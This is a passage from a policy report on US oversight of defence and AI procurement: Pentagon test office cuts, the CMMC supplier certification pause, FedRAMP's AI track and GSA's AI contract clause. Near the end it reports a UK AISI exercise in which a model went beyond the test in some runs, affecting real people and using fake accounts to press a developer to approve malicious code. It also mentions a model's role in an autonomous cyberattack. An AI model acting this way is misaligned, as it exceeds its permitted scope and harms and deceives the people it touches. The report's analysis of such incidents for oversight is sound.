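| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
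| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has since won back 15 posts, and cyber assessment is almost at its old strength. Land warfare has barely recovered.

The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the removed programmes had ended or merged, so removing them was not a loss of oversight. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

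The remaining staff told GAO that they were covering more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A stopped contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites GAO.

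These warnings come from people with an interest in their own office, and they concern what might go wrong. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the staff's account is consistent with the numbers, and the gap in oversight is largest in the middle tier, where the department is moving fastest. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the middle tier. In February 2026 it was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier projects, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worry that the services could choose this route partly to avoid tests.

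The Department of Defense has an argument for the cuts. Its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more people who test weapons, along with better ranges and equipment. An extra tester may well find more faults than an extra official who comments on test plans. But most of those testers work for the services that want the weapons. If the overseers go, the department loses the reviewers with the least reason to accept a flattering report, much as FedRAMP loses an independent reviewer when a 20x applicant needs no sponsor.

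### The case for slower review

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin both ran the testing office before the cuts, so they are hardly neutral. They worry that the Pentagon can now field software faster than anyone can find out whether it works. But they accept that software must change quickly and don't ask for a return to the old pace. Instead, they want evidence from developers' early tests to count towards the final assessment.

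Their strongest evidence concerns connections between systems. A drone can pass every test alone and then fail to link with a Navy ship, or an AI guidance system can fail when an enemy jams its signals. They say troops have discovered faults like these only after receiving the equipment. In one experiment, the Navy quickly sent out new software over the air, but checking that it worked with other systems took much longer. Short development cycles still require this checking, and frequent updates require it more often.

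Schmidt and Guertin expect simulations and AI tools to let small teams test far more cases, but they think most of these tools are too immature to replace experienced testers. Simulators are also hard to build. The first attempt at one for the F-35 failed, and its makers had to start again. The finished version is excellent, but it was ready only after the factory had produced more than 1,000 aircraft, so the faults it revealed were more expensive to fix.

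That case supports testing earlier more than testing slowly. The department bought the aircraft before the simulator was ready, much as agencies adopted Microsoft's GCC High before FedRAMP finished its review.

The right amount of review also depends on the software. A broken leave-booking system is an inconvenience, and users can return to the old version the same day, but a targeting system may fail for the first time in combat. The pathway covers both, so a review rule that suits leave booking could be dangerous for targeting.

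Programmes on the fast route are already falling short on security testing. Only four of 19 middle-tier programmes told GAO that they had completed or planned the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to their next stage, compared with three of 12 the year before.

### Why the cuts took hold faster than the reforms

Hegseth's cut to the testing office changed its work within about a month, but most large weapon programmes still don't use the pathway ten months or more after he made it the default. He could eliminate posts with one memorandum, whereas adopting the pathway takes a separate decision in every programme, by people who have to learn a new way of working.

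The Department of Defense (2020) admitted in a training plan that programme managers and contracting officers often had limited familiarity with software and Agile. The department then lost some of the people it had been training. Three weeks after the March 2025 order, Hegseth opened a resignation scheme to eligible civilian staff. By June, more than 48,000 employees, or 6.3 per cent of the workforce, had approval to leave under it. Of 48 weapon programmes that GAO examined, 40 reported staffing problems. One lost 38 per cent of its core team in a year and replaced only a third of those who left.

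Funding rules also hold programmes back. It is awkward for a team to justify its spending years ahead when users will decide later what it should build. Outside the budget pilot, teams also have to divide their money between development, purchase and maintenance, although for software these are often the same work. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) describes incentives to spend money quickly and a habit of judging success by how much a programme has spent, neither of which rewards a manager for stopping a failing project early.

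Pentagon officials who approve software, like their civilian counterparts, can be blamed for a breach, and Hicks's order did little to change that. The order would have more force if officials had to give written reasons for refusing to reuse an approval, and if the office that did the original review took the blame for any flaw it missed.

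## What happened when the Pentagon required cybersecurity certification of its suppliers?

Unlike FedRAMP, which approves products, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) approves companies. To win certain Pentagon contracts, a firm that handles sensitive defence information must show that its own network is secure, and so must many of its subcontractors. This makes CMMC a close precedent for AI, because some of the worst risks depend on how a developer runs its own systems, including how well it guards its model weights.

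Progress has been slow. Congress wanted a framework by February 1, 2020, according to the Federal Register (2024). In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside assessments, four months before it would have started to apply to many suppliers.

### Why the Pentagon stopped taking suppliers' word

Since 2016 the Department of Defense has made contractors that hold controlled unclassified information follow 110 security requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The law or government policy protects this information, which includes some engineering drawings, although it isn't secret. Contractors accepted the requirements when they signed their contracts, but the department had no reliable way to know whether they complied.

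For its 2019 *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*, the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. It dropped 17 whose contracts had expired, who held no controlled unclassified information, or who kept it on government networks. It found security failings at the remaining nine, including weak passwords, missing multi-factor log-ins, known but unfixed vulnerabilities, and unprotected data on removable drives. In a separate case, classified information sat on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years.

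The auditors did not pick the nine firms at random, so we can't use the results to estimate how many of the other 12,000 were failing. The findings about the department itself are more informative. Its contracting offices had no process for checking a supplier's security before or after awarding a contract, and they didn't always know which contracts involved sensitive information. The inspector general recommended that the offices start checking suppliers at least once a year. The department eventually gave most of that work to private assessors instead.

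An interim rule of September 2020 required contracting officers to verify suppliers' security. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* noted that the rule covered only contracts the department awarded or extended after November 30 of that year. In 2023 the inspector general was still reporting weaknesses, drawing on audits and fraud investigations for a special report, *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information*.

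### How a supplier gets certified

CMMC adds few new safeguards. Its main purpose is to check that suppliers have the ones they already owe. GAO describes three levels:

| Level | Information the supplier handles | Requirements | Who assesses the supplier | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The supplier itself | Every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited private firm if the information is defence-related, otherwise the supplier itself | Every three years |
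| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 134 | The department's own assessment centre | Every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

The programme that needs the work chooses the required level based on how sensitive the information is, and a contracting officer puts it in the invitation to bid. The winning bidder must hold the required status by the time it gets the contract. A private organization called The Cyber AB authorizes the assessment firms, which must first pass a Level 2 assessment by government staff. As with FedRAMP, the companies being assessed hire their assessors.

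If a prime contract requires a third-party assessment, subcontractors that handle controlled unclassified information under that contract need one too, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). A machine shop that makes valves from a shipbuilder's controlled drawings could therefore need a certificate even if it has never dealt with the Pentagon.

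The department's standard cybersecurity clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, also requires suppliers that store this information in an outside cloud service to use one that meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate level. FedRAMP's standards therefore affect the cloud services private defence firms buy for themselves. This helps explain why contractors using Microsoft's GCC High were so anxious for FedRAMP to approve it.

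### From launch to suspension

The first version of CMMC appeared in 2020, and suppliers complained that it was complicated and expensive. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version, with estimated costs of $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type of assessment. In October 2024 it completed the rule establishing the programme, and in September 2025 it completed the rule adding the programme to contracts. A three-year introduction began on November 10, 2025, starting with self-assessments. Third-party assessments were to follow in Phase 2, starting on November 10, 2026.

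On July 13, 2026, the department halted Phase 2 but kept the self-assessments, as Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*. Government research had suggested the rule would drive many businesses out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, also cites a shortage of assessors.

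Existing security clauses still bind suppliers, as Taft's *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program* explains. The department plans to enforce these clauses through self-assessments and some inspections by its own staff. It has therefore largely gone back to relying on what suppliers say about themselves, although they must now assess themselves formally and repeat their assurances every year.

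A task force had 60 days to review the whole scheme, including alternatives to third-party assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. Near the end of that period, officials were still reading more than 10,000 pages of comments. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the scheme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

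### Were there enough assessors?

About 200,000 companies supply the department, which expects 35 per cent of them to need a third-party assessment at Level 2. That is 70,000 companies, or about 23,300 assessments a year if each company needs one every three years.

In December 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment firms. Each would have had to complete about 250 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day. The firms could use 633 certified assessors. A team of three assessors that spent two weeks on each company would finish 25 a year. At that rate, all 633 could assess about 5,300 companies a year, less than a quarter of the number needed, and the first round would take 13 years. If each team spent only one week per company, they would still complete less than half the number needed.

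The team size and the two weeks are guesses, and demand would build gradually as contracts came up for award. But on these assumptions the scheme would need about 2,800 assessors. That is within the projected need of 2,000 to 3,000 given in LowerPlane's *CMMC 2.0* (2026), a company blog post. In Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026), experts also said that thousands were necessary.

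By the LowerPlane blog's unofficial count, about 1,042 of 76,598 "registered DoD contractors", or 1.4 per cent, held a Level 2 or Level 3 certificate in early 2026. The total of 76,598 is much too small to include every supplier, but it is close to the number that would need a third-party assessment, so the 1.4 per cent rate may be about right for that group.

If the count is accurate, the shortage of assessors can't fully explain the slow start. Even at the slower pace assumed above, assessors could complete several thousand assessments a year. Many companies were probably waiting until they had to apply, and others may not have been ready. A firm considering training more assessors would also have had good reason to wait, since the department had already redesigned the scheme once.

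GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors or for small firms leaving the market. Officials replied that these problems were outside their control and that they could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. GAO pointed out that waivers would not address the causes and that too many would defeat the purpose of the scheme. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems, and four months later it suspended Phase 2.

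The department's own buyers were not ready either. By September 2025, only 267 had finished the introductory CMMC course, which had been available since February. The office that runs the scheme wanted about 113,000 to take it within a year of the scheme's start. A buyer who doesn't understand the CMMC levels may require an expensive assessment the work doesn't need, or leave out an assessment the work needs.

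### What suppliers objected to, and how the department replied

Cost has been the main complaint, especially among small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the suppliers. At the top of the department's range, an assessment every three years averages about $39,000 a year. A machine shop that makes $30,000 a year from defence parts would do better to give up the work. SC Media cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

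In March 2025 the department answered that contractors could include the cost in their rates. The official Stacy Bostjanick said in Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) that programmes would need bigger budgets because contractors are "going to pass it on to the government." This answer is reasonable for a large contractor with steady government business, but less helpful to a small firm that must pay for an assessment before it knows whether it will win the contract.

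Some of the cost is also for safeguards that suppliers were already supposed to have, which is why the department's estimates cover only the assessment. A firm that faces a large bill for new security equipment has probably been breaking its contract for years. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the department halted the program partly because firms had trouble meeting existing standards. If so, the department relaxed the check partly because too many suppliers would have failed it.

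Suppliers' complaints about the department's labelling are more justified. Whether a firm needs a third-party assessment depends on the information it receives, but officials label that information inconsistently. The inspector general found in 2019 that contracting offices had no process for marking sensitive documents. In September 2026 the department's information office was still reporting complaints that inconsistent marking caused "operational friction" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Better labelling would spare some firms the expense of an assessment without weakening security.

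Universities that do military research want more flexible requirements and more help from the Pentagon's experts, as Cummings (2026) explains in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*. The Pentagon already offers free training, advice and security tools. One of its schemes had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025, far fewer than the roughly 150,000 small businesses among its suppliers.

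The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, now makes some of the critics' arguments. She told a conference in September 2026 that "Compliance doesn't equal security" and that an assessment shows only how things stand on one day. She also complained that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a factory's machines running during a cyberattack. She is right that a check every three years will miss a lot. But a self-assessment also covers only one day, and the person doing it has more reason to be generous than an outside assessor.

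According to Davies, more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause and some reform. That is a modest majority, given that many respondents would have had to pay for assessments. The assessment firms asked how the department would now prove that suppliers follow the rules, and Davies admitted that the department had not yet worked this out. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie Arrington, who created the Software Fast Track, argued against loosening the standard (Arrington, 2026).

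### Did suppliers become more secure?

There seems to be no public evidence on whether certification reduces breaches. The obvious test is to compare breaches at certified suppliers with those at similar uncertified firms. The Defense Department has some of the data, since contractors report security incidents to its Cyber Crime Center. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 incidents. But comparing counts from before and after certification could mislead, because a firm that improves its monitoring will notice and report more attacks.

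In July 2026 the Pentagon was still asking suppliers whether their self-assessments had improved security or were "performed only for compliance purposes", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents the interests of small businesses within the government. The Pentagon would have done better to collect this evidence from the start.

Two vendor surveys, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, suggest that contractors grew more confident about compliance while their ability to prove it fell behind, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*. If that is right, self-assessment has the same weakness the inspector general found in 2019. The findings are also evidence against the idea that suppliers merely produced documents, since many apparently lack even those.

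MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a third survey, in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it after the pause, and their spending on security had changed little. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC services, and its respondents are probably keener on certification than the average supplier. Some firms may expect the requirement to return, and others may have already spent most of the money. Still, the survey suggests that a credible deadline can change what firms do even if the government later withdraws it.

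There is also little evidence that suppliers left the defence market because of CMMC. The research behind the suspension forecast departures and GAO listed them as a risk, but neither counted firms that had left for this reason. Such a count would be hard to produce because small suppliers leave defence work for many reasons.

### An AI security rule built on CMMC

In December 2025, seven months before the suspension, Congress told the department to extend this approach to AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI systems that the department acquires. The department must build the framework onto existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. It must then change its contract rules to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems to comply. In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring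 calls the provision "an important first".

The framework must cover:

- insiders who might steal or sabotage a system, and security training for staff,
- counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from,
- tampering with AI systems, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems or data, and
- continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

The most capable systems come first, and the strictest requirements for them must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The department must also weigh the benefits against the downside of slowing AI development, which it could easily use to argue for milder rules.

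Section 1513 explicitly covers model weights, which makes spillover more likely. Guarding only the Pentagon's copy would achieve little if a thief could take an identical file from the company's commercial servers.

The section hardly touches model behaviour. Protection against tampering and data poisoning would help to stop an outsider from making a model misbehave. But the section doesn't require anyone to test whether a model that nobody has tampered with deceives its users, invents facts or ignores instructions. It protects the software that developers use to evaluate a model's trustworthiness without requiring them to use it. Another part of the same act, section 1533, comes closer. It creates a team to set assessment and oversight requirements for the department's AI models, according to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. (ARI lobbied for section 1513.)

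The department appears not to have published the framework. Congress set no deadline for the framework itself, but it required a status update within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a July commentary in the Washington Examiner, noted that this date had passed. The department could still write the security requirements while it reforms CMMC, but designing the checks would be hard before it decides who will carry them out.

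Government staff do the assessments for Level 3 of CMMC, so it doesn't have to wait for a private assessment market to grow. The same approach could work for the few companies that build the most capable AI models. It would be much harder to extend to every contractor that hosts or deploys AI for the Pentagon, and section 1513 covers those contractors too.

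## What does the US government now require of the AI products it buys?

Three sets of rules apply to most AI assistants that civilian agencies buy in late 2026. FedRAMP reviews the security of the cloud service that runs the assistant. White House memoranda cover what agencies should ask vendors for and how they should manage risky uses. Since October 19, a GSA contract clause has also put some duties directly on vendors. Together these rules produce a lot of paperwork about AI models, but they require testing by someone other than the developer only for the riskiest uses. In those cases, the buying agency must test how the model behaves before people rely on it.

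### FedRAMP's priority track for AI

On August 12, 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, which represents agencies' heads of technology, "urgently requested" that FedRAMP speed up approval of AI chat services, according to GSA. FedRAMP opened a priority track six days later. The track is for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely, and FedRAMP (2025) sets five criteria:

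- The service has the controls that large organizations expect, such as single sign-on and permissions tied to a worker's role.
- It keeps customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission.
- At least five major agencies want it, or the Council recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.
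- It can meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x within two months.

The criteria concern access, data, demand and speed. A chatbot that invented court cases or helped users write malicious software could satisfy all five.

In January 2024, FedRAMP published a draft of its *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*, an earlier scheme for moving AI services up the authorization queue. The draft states that authorization "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality" of a service, and that agencies have to judge this for themselves.

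In the draft, FedRAMP asked vendors for a score on at least one public benchmark and planned to require a score in the top quarter of that benchmark's leaderboard. The suggested benchmarks measured abilities such as common-sense reasoning, writing code and matching images to text. None measured safety, and FedRAMP planned to use the scores only to decide which services could skip the queue. The final version allowed up to 12 AI services to do so, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech* (2024). The 2025 criteria don't include a benchmark.

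A vendor on the priority track gets extra help before it submits its evidence and can submit outside the normal window. After approval, FedRAMP and its Board also offer support "to encourage adoption", which is an unusual role for a reviewing body. FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High largely because agencies already depended on it, and encouraging adoption helps create the same dependence. The promotion comes after the first review, but it could still make FedRAMP reluctant to withdraw an approval later.

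As of June 2026, FedRAMP's list of prioritized services had one entry, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI had planned to complete authorization at the lowest 20x level by early November 2025, and agencies were using the authorized service by August 2026. Perplexity received its Class C authorization in November 2026. Some AI products, such as Google's Gemini app and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, did not need the new track because they had received approval through the older procedure before the new one opened.

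### How a new model enters an approved service

FedRAMP authorizes a service, and the vendor can later change the model inside it. In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack, in which the AI carried out steps without a person directing each one.

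FedRAMP's 2025 rules on change notices treated a new model in an approved AI service as an ordinary improvement, as long as the model exposed no federal data to another service. The vendor could release the model and then tell agencies within ten business days. Changes that affected federal data in a new way, such as training a model on it, required advance notice.

The rule makes sense if the only worry is outsiders getting at federal data, because a new model doesn't change the servers, log-ins or encryption. It makes less sense when the model can act on its own. An assistant connected to an agency's email and files has much the same access as an employee, so if the new model can carry out an attack and the old one couldn't, the security of the whole service has changed even though the usual security controls are the same.

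The FedRAMP procedure did not require anyone to determine, before agencies got GPT-5.6, whether the attack was relevant to how office workers would use ChatGPT. It may have had little relevance. Officials may also have known a good deal about the model, since the government has other ways to examine leading models before release.

### What the White House memoranda require

The White House budget office, OMB, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. Neither covers national security systems.

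The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone gets a disability benefit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep a human in a position to intervene, and give people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

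This is the closest the federal rules come to requiring a safety test before use, but it applies only to a particular use of a model. An agency that tests whether a chatbot summarizes medical files correctly has no reason to test whether the same chatbot can help design a pathogen. Each agency also does its own testing, so agencies can duplicate each other's work, a problem FedRAMP was created to end for cloud security.

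The second memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies buying AI to negotiate contract terms that let them monitor a system's performance, keep control of their data, and switch vendors without losing their work. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without that agency's consent. The memorandum also directs agencies to favour American AI.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out an executive order that allows agencies to buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and the second requires it to be politically neutral.

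M-26-04 has the most to say about what vendors must document. At a minimum, an agency should get four things:

- the vendor's acceptable use policy,
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer built and tested the product,
- guidance for users, and
- a way for users to report bad output.

An agency that wants more information can ask about the model's training, evaluation results, the controls available to customers, and any changes other companies have made to the model. Agencies are supposed to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

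Leading developers already publish most of the basic documents, so the memorandum requires little extra work from them, and the government learns little that it couldn't have read online. The memorandum may do more good with smaller vendors that resell someone else's model and have never written any documentation. System cards often include the results of safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities, so a rule about political bias does give buyers some safety evidence. But the developer chooses the tests and reports its own results, which makes this closer to an attestation than to assurance, in the terms used earlier.

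### GSA's contract clause

The memoranda bind agencies and affect vendors only through contracts, so GSA wrote a standard clause for AI purchases. The clause is intended for the government-wide contract vehicles listed by Alston & Bird, including the Federal Supply Schedule. GSA published a draft in March 2026, a heavily revised version on June 17, and a final text at the end of September.

The final clause is a "class deviation" from GSA's purchasing regulation, which in practice makes it policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, as Will explains. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, but contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing ones.

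| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Licence for "any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals based on the vendor's own policies | Narrower licence; ban on refusals gone | Neither provision appears in Will's summary |
| Foreign components | American AI only, down to the components | Risk-based screening for foreign control | Screening, with exemptions for fully open models and open-source components |
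| Model changes | Seven days' notice of weaker guardrails; 15 or 30 days to evaluate a successor | Same evaluation periods | Seven days' notice; access to successors |
| Buyer testing | Automated tests at any time | Kept | Kept; government may suspend use at any time |
| Documentation | Existing documents on request | Trade secrets exempt | Still owed on request, including on "unbiased AI principles" |

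#### Could a vendor's safeguards refuse a government user?

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses. The draft would have barred AI systems from refusing to produce an output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but it would not have required the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights.

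This clause would have removed some safeguards. Developers train some refusals into a model and add others with separate filters that check requests and answers. The trained refusals could apparently have stayed, but the vendor would have had to switch off the filters for government users. Developers often use filters to block help with weapons or cyberattacks, and filters are the easiest safeguard to update when someone finds a way around the others.

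GSA reasonably worried that an agency's analysis tool might stop working because a company disapproves of the analysis. But GSA could have protected lawful work by listing the refusals it objected to.

GSA dropped the ban in June, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says GSA also pulled back the broad licence after "substantial pushback from industry". The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the change.

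#### Foreign and open models

The March draft prohibited any AI component that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. Taken literally, this could have excluded many products, since AI developers use open-source code written by programmers in other countries. The June draft replaced the ban with screening for foreign control but passed many duties down the supply chain to the companies that developed or operated the model.

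Chipmakers and software firms objected that the developer of an open model may have no contract with the government and may not know that the government is using its work. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia expected the rule to exclude open models from government contracts. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it couldn't control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell to the government, wrote that "Contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control".

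GSA conceded much of this. The foreign-control requirements no longer have to cover models whose makers publish their architecture, weights, code and data. This exemption is narrow because most well-known open models come with weights but not training data. Among subcontractors, the clause now applies only to those that handle government data. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors.

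Nvidia had argued, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That principle works well for protecting data but poorly for finding out whether a model is safe. If an agency buys a chatbot from a company that runs another firm's open model on its own servers, the model's developer may never handle government data. The developer would then have no obligations under the clause, although it knows the most about what the model can do. The seller can promise only what it has learned from the developer's public documents or from its own tests.

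#### Notice when a model changes

Under the March draft, a contractor had seven days to report a change that materially increased bias, weakened guardrails or made answers less truthful. The contractor had to explain the purpose of the change and how it had been evaluated. The final text keeps the seven-day deadline.

The March deadline started on the day the contractor identified the problem. A vendor that tested each update carefully would therefore have more to report than one that did no testing. Requiring a standard set of tests for every update would fix this, because vendors couldn't avoid reporting problems by skipping the tests.

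The March draft also gave agencies time to try a new model. The contractor had to make a "reasonable effort" to provide a successor for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old model, or 15 days for a minor version. PilieroMazza found the same periods in the June draft. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology blogger's post, praises the final clause for combining notice of changes with access to successors and the right to test them, and recommends the structure to private buyers. This is one person's advice, but advocates of the lever hope private buyers will copy government terms in this way.

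As drafted in March, the evaluation period protects continuity more than safety. It applies when a vendor removes an old model. If the vendor adds a powerful new model and keeps the old one, as can happen in a service that offers several models, the agency's staff can start using the new one on the first day. The clause was not in force when GPT-5.6 reached agencies, but even if the March wording had applied, it would have delayed the new models only if someone in government had decided to wait.

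#### The government's right to test

GSA kept its testing rights in all three versions. Under the March draft, the government could run automated tests of the product at any time, using its own questions. The vendor had to supply the tools. The tests would cover the product as government users receive it, with its filters and settings. This is much better than testing the model alone, because two products built on the same model can behave very differently.

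The vendor had no right to see the test questions. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, objected to undisclosed methods and asked for a risk standard like NIST's. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training their models to answer them, but it also means that a developer that fails can't tell whether the test was any good. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a compromise GSA proposed in June, under which it would reveal its benchmarks only if it acted against a vendor because of the results.

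The government can impose limited penalties. It can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. If the government ends a contract because of the vendor's breach, the vendor's bill for decommissioning the system can't exceed 25 per cent of the order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

But the clause doesn't commit GSA to testing any product on any schedule, or to sharing results among agencies. A small agency with no AI specialists will probably never run a test. If GSA ran the tests centrally and gave every agency the results, the right to test would be far more useful, and vendors would deal with one tester instead of dozens.

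#### Arguments about bias

The political language in the drafts drew more protest than the testing provisions. The March draft required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The final version mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

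*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who thinks the executive order's requirement is unworkable both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the final clause a significant improvement but warned that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant.

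Her complaint matters for assurance as well as for free speech. A test needs a definition of failure that two laboratories would apply in the same way, such as "gives the wrong dose for a named drug." "Contains unsolicited ideological content" doesn't meet that standard. Vendors who expect political tests will also be less willing to hand over candid documents about their models' flaws, including flaws unrelated to politics.

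The Alliance for Digital Innovation saw many improvements in the clause but still expected parts of it to discourage companies from selling to the government. Over the summer, some firms had warned that they might look for government contracts outside GSA. An agency with its own contracting office could award them such contracts, which limits the clause's force.

### What is still missing

Most of the items below are "partly required" because the rules cover security but not behaviour, or give the government a right that no one is required to use. Misuse safeguards are covered least. A vendor must report if its guardrails become weaker, but this duty doesn't apply to a product that never had any.

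| Assurance item | Status | What the rules provide |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Partly required | Agencies must test high-impact uses beforehand, unless they get a waiver. The GSA clause lets the government test other products. Neither rule requires a test for dangerous capabilities. |
| Misuse safeguards | Absent | Vendors supply an acceptable use policy and report weakened guardrails, but there is no minimum standard for the guardrails. |
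| Incident reports | Partly required | Vendors report security incidents under FedRAMP and material violations of the GSA clause within 72 hours. Harmful behaviour that is neither need not be reported. |
| Outside audit | Partly required | A third-party assessor checks the security of the cloud service. Developers describe the model's behaviour themselves. |
| Change control | Partly required | Agencies get notice of changes and some time with a successor before the old model goes. They have no general right to approve a new model before the vendor releases it. |

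## What would an authorization of AI systems have to test?

A FedRAMP assessor can check each safeguard on a service's list. An office that authorized AI systems would need a different kind of evidence about the model, because nobody can write a complete list of what a language model will do. Developers train a model instead of writing its rules, so testers learn how it behaves by trying it, and they can try it in only a small sample of the situations where people will use it.

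### Why behaviour is harder to approve than a security control

An assessor with a full list of a payroll service's connections can test whether every one is encrypted, and an encrypted connection handles every message the same way. An AI model, by contrast, may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rewords it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that small changes to an AI system's input can cause chaotic changes in its output, and that typically no formal theory guarantees how it will behave.

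They also explain how separate reviews can miss a danger that none of them covers. Security testers might look for familiar software flaws in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both could pass the robot, even though a doctored image in front of its camera would make it move dangerously.

A model can also behave differently each time it takes the same test. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise 43 times on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its usual cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's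 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Nine runs in 43 is about 21 per cent. If that was the true rate, a tester who ran the exercise only five times would have had a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

#### What a clean result proves

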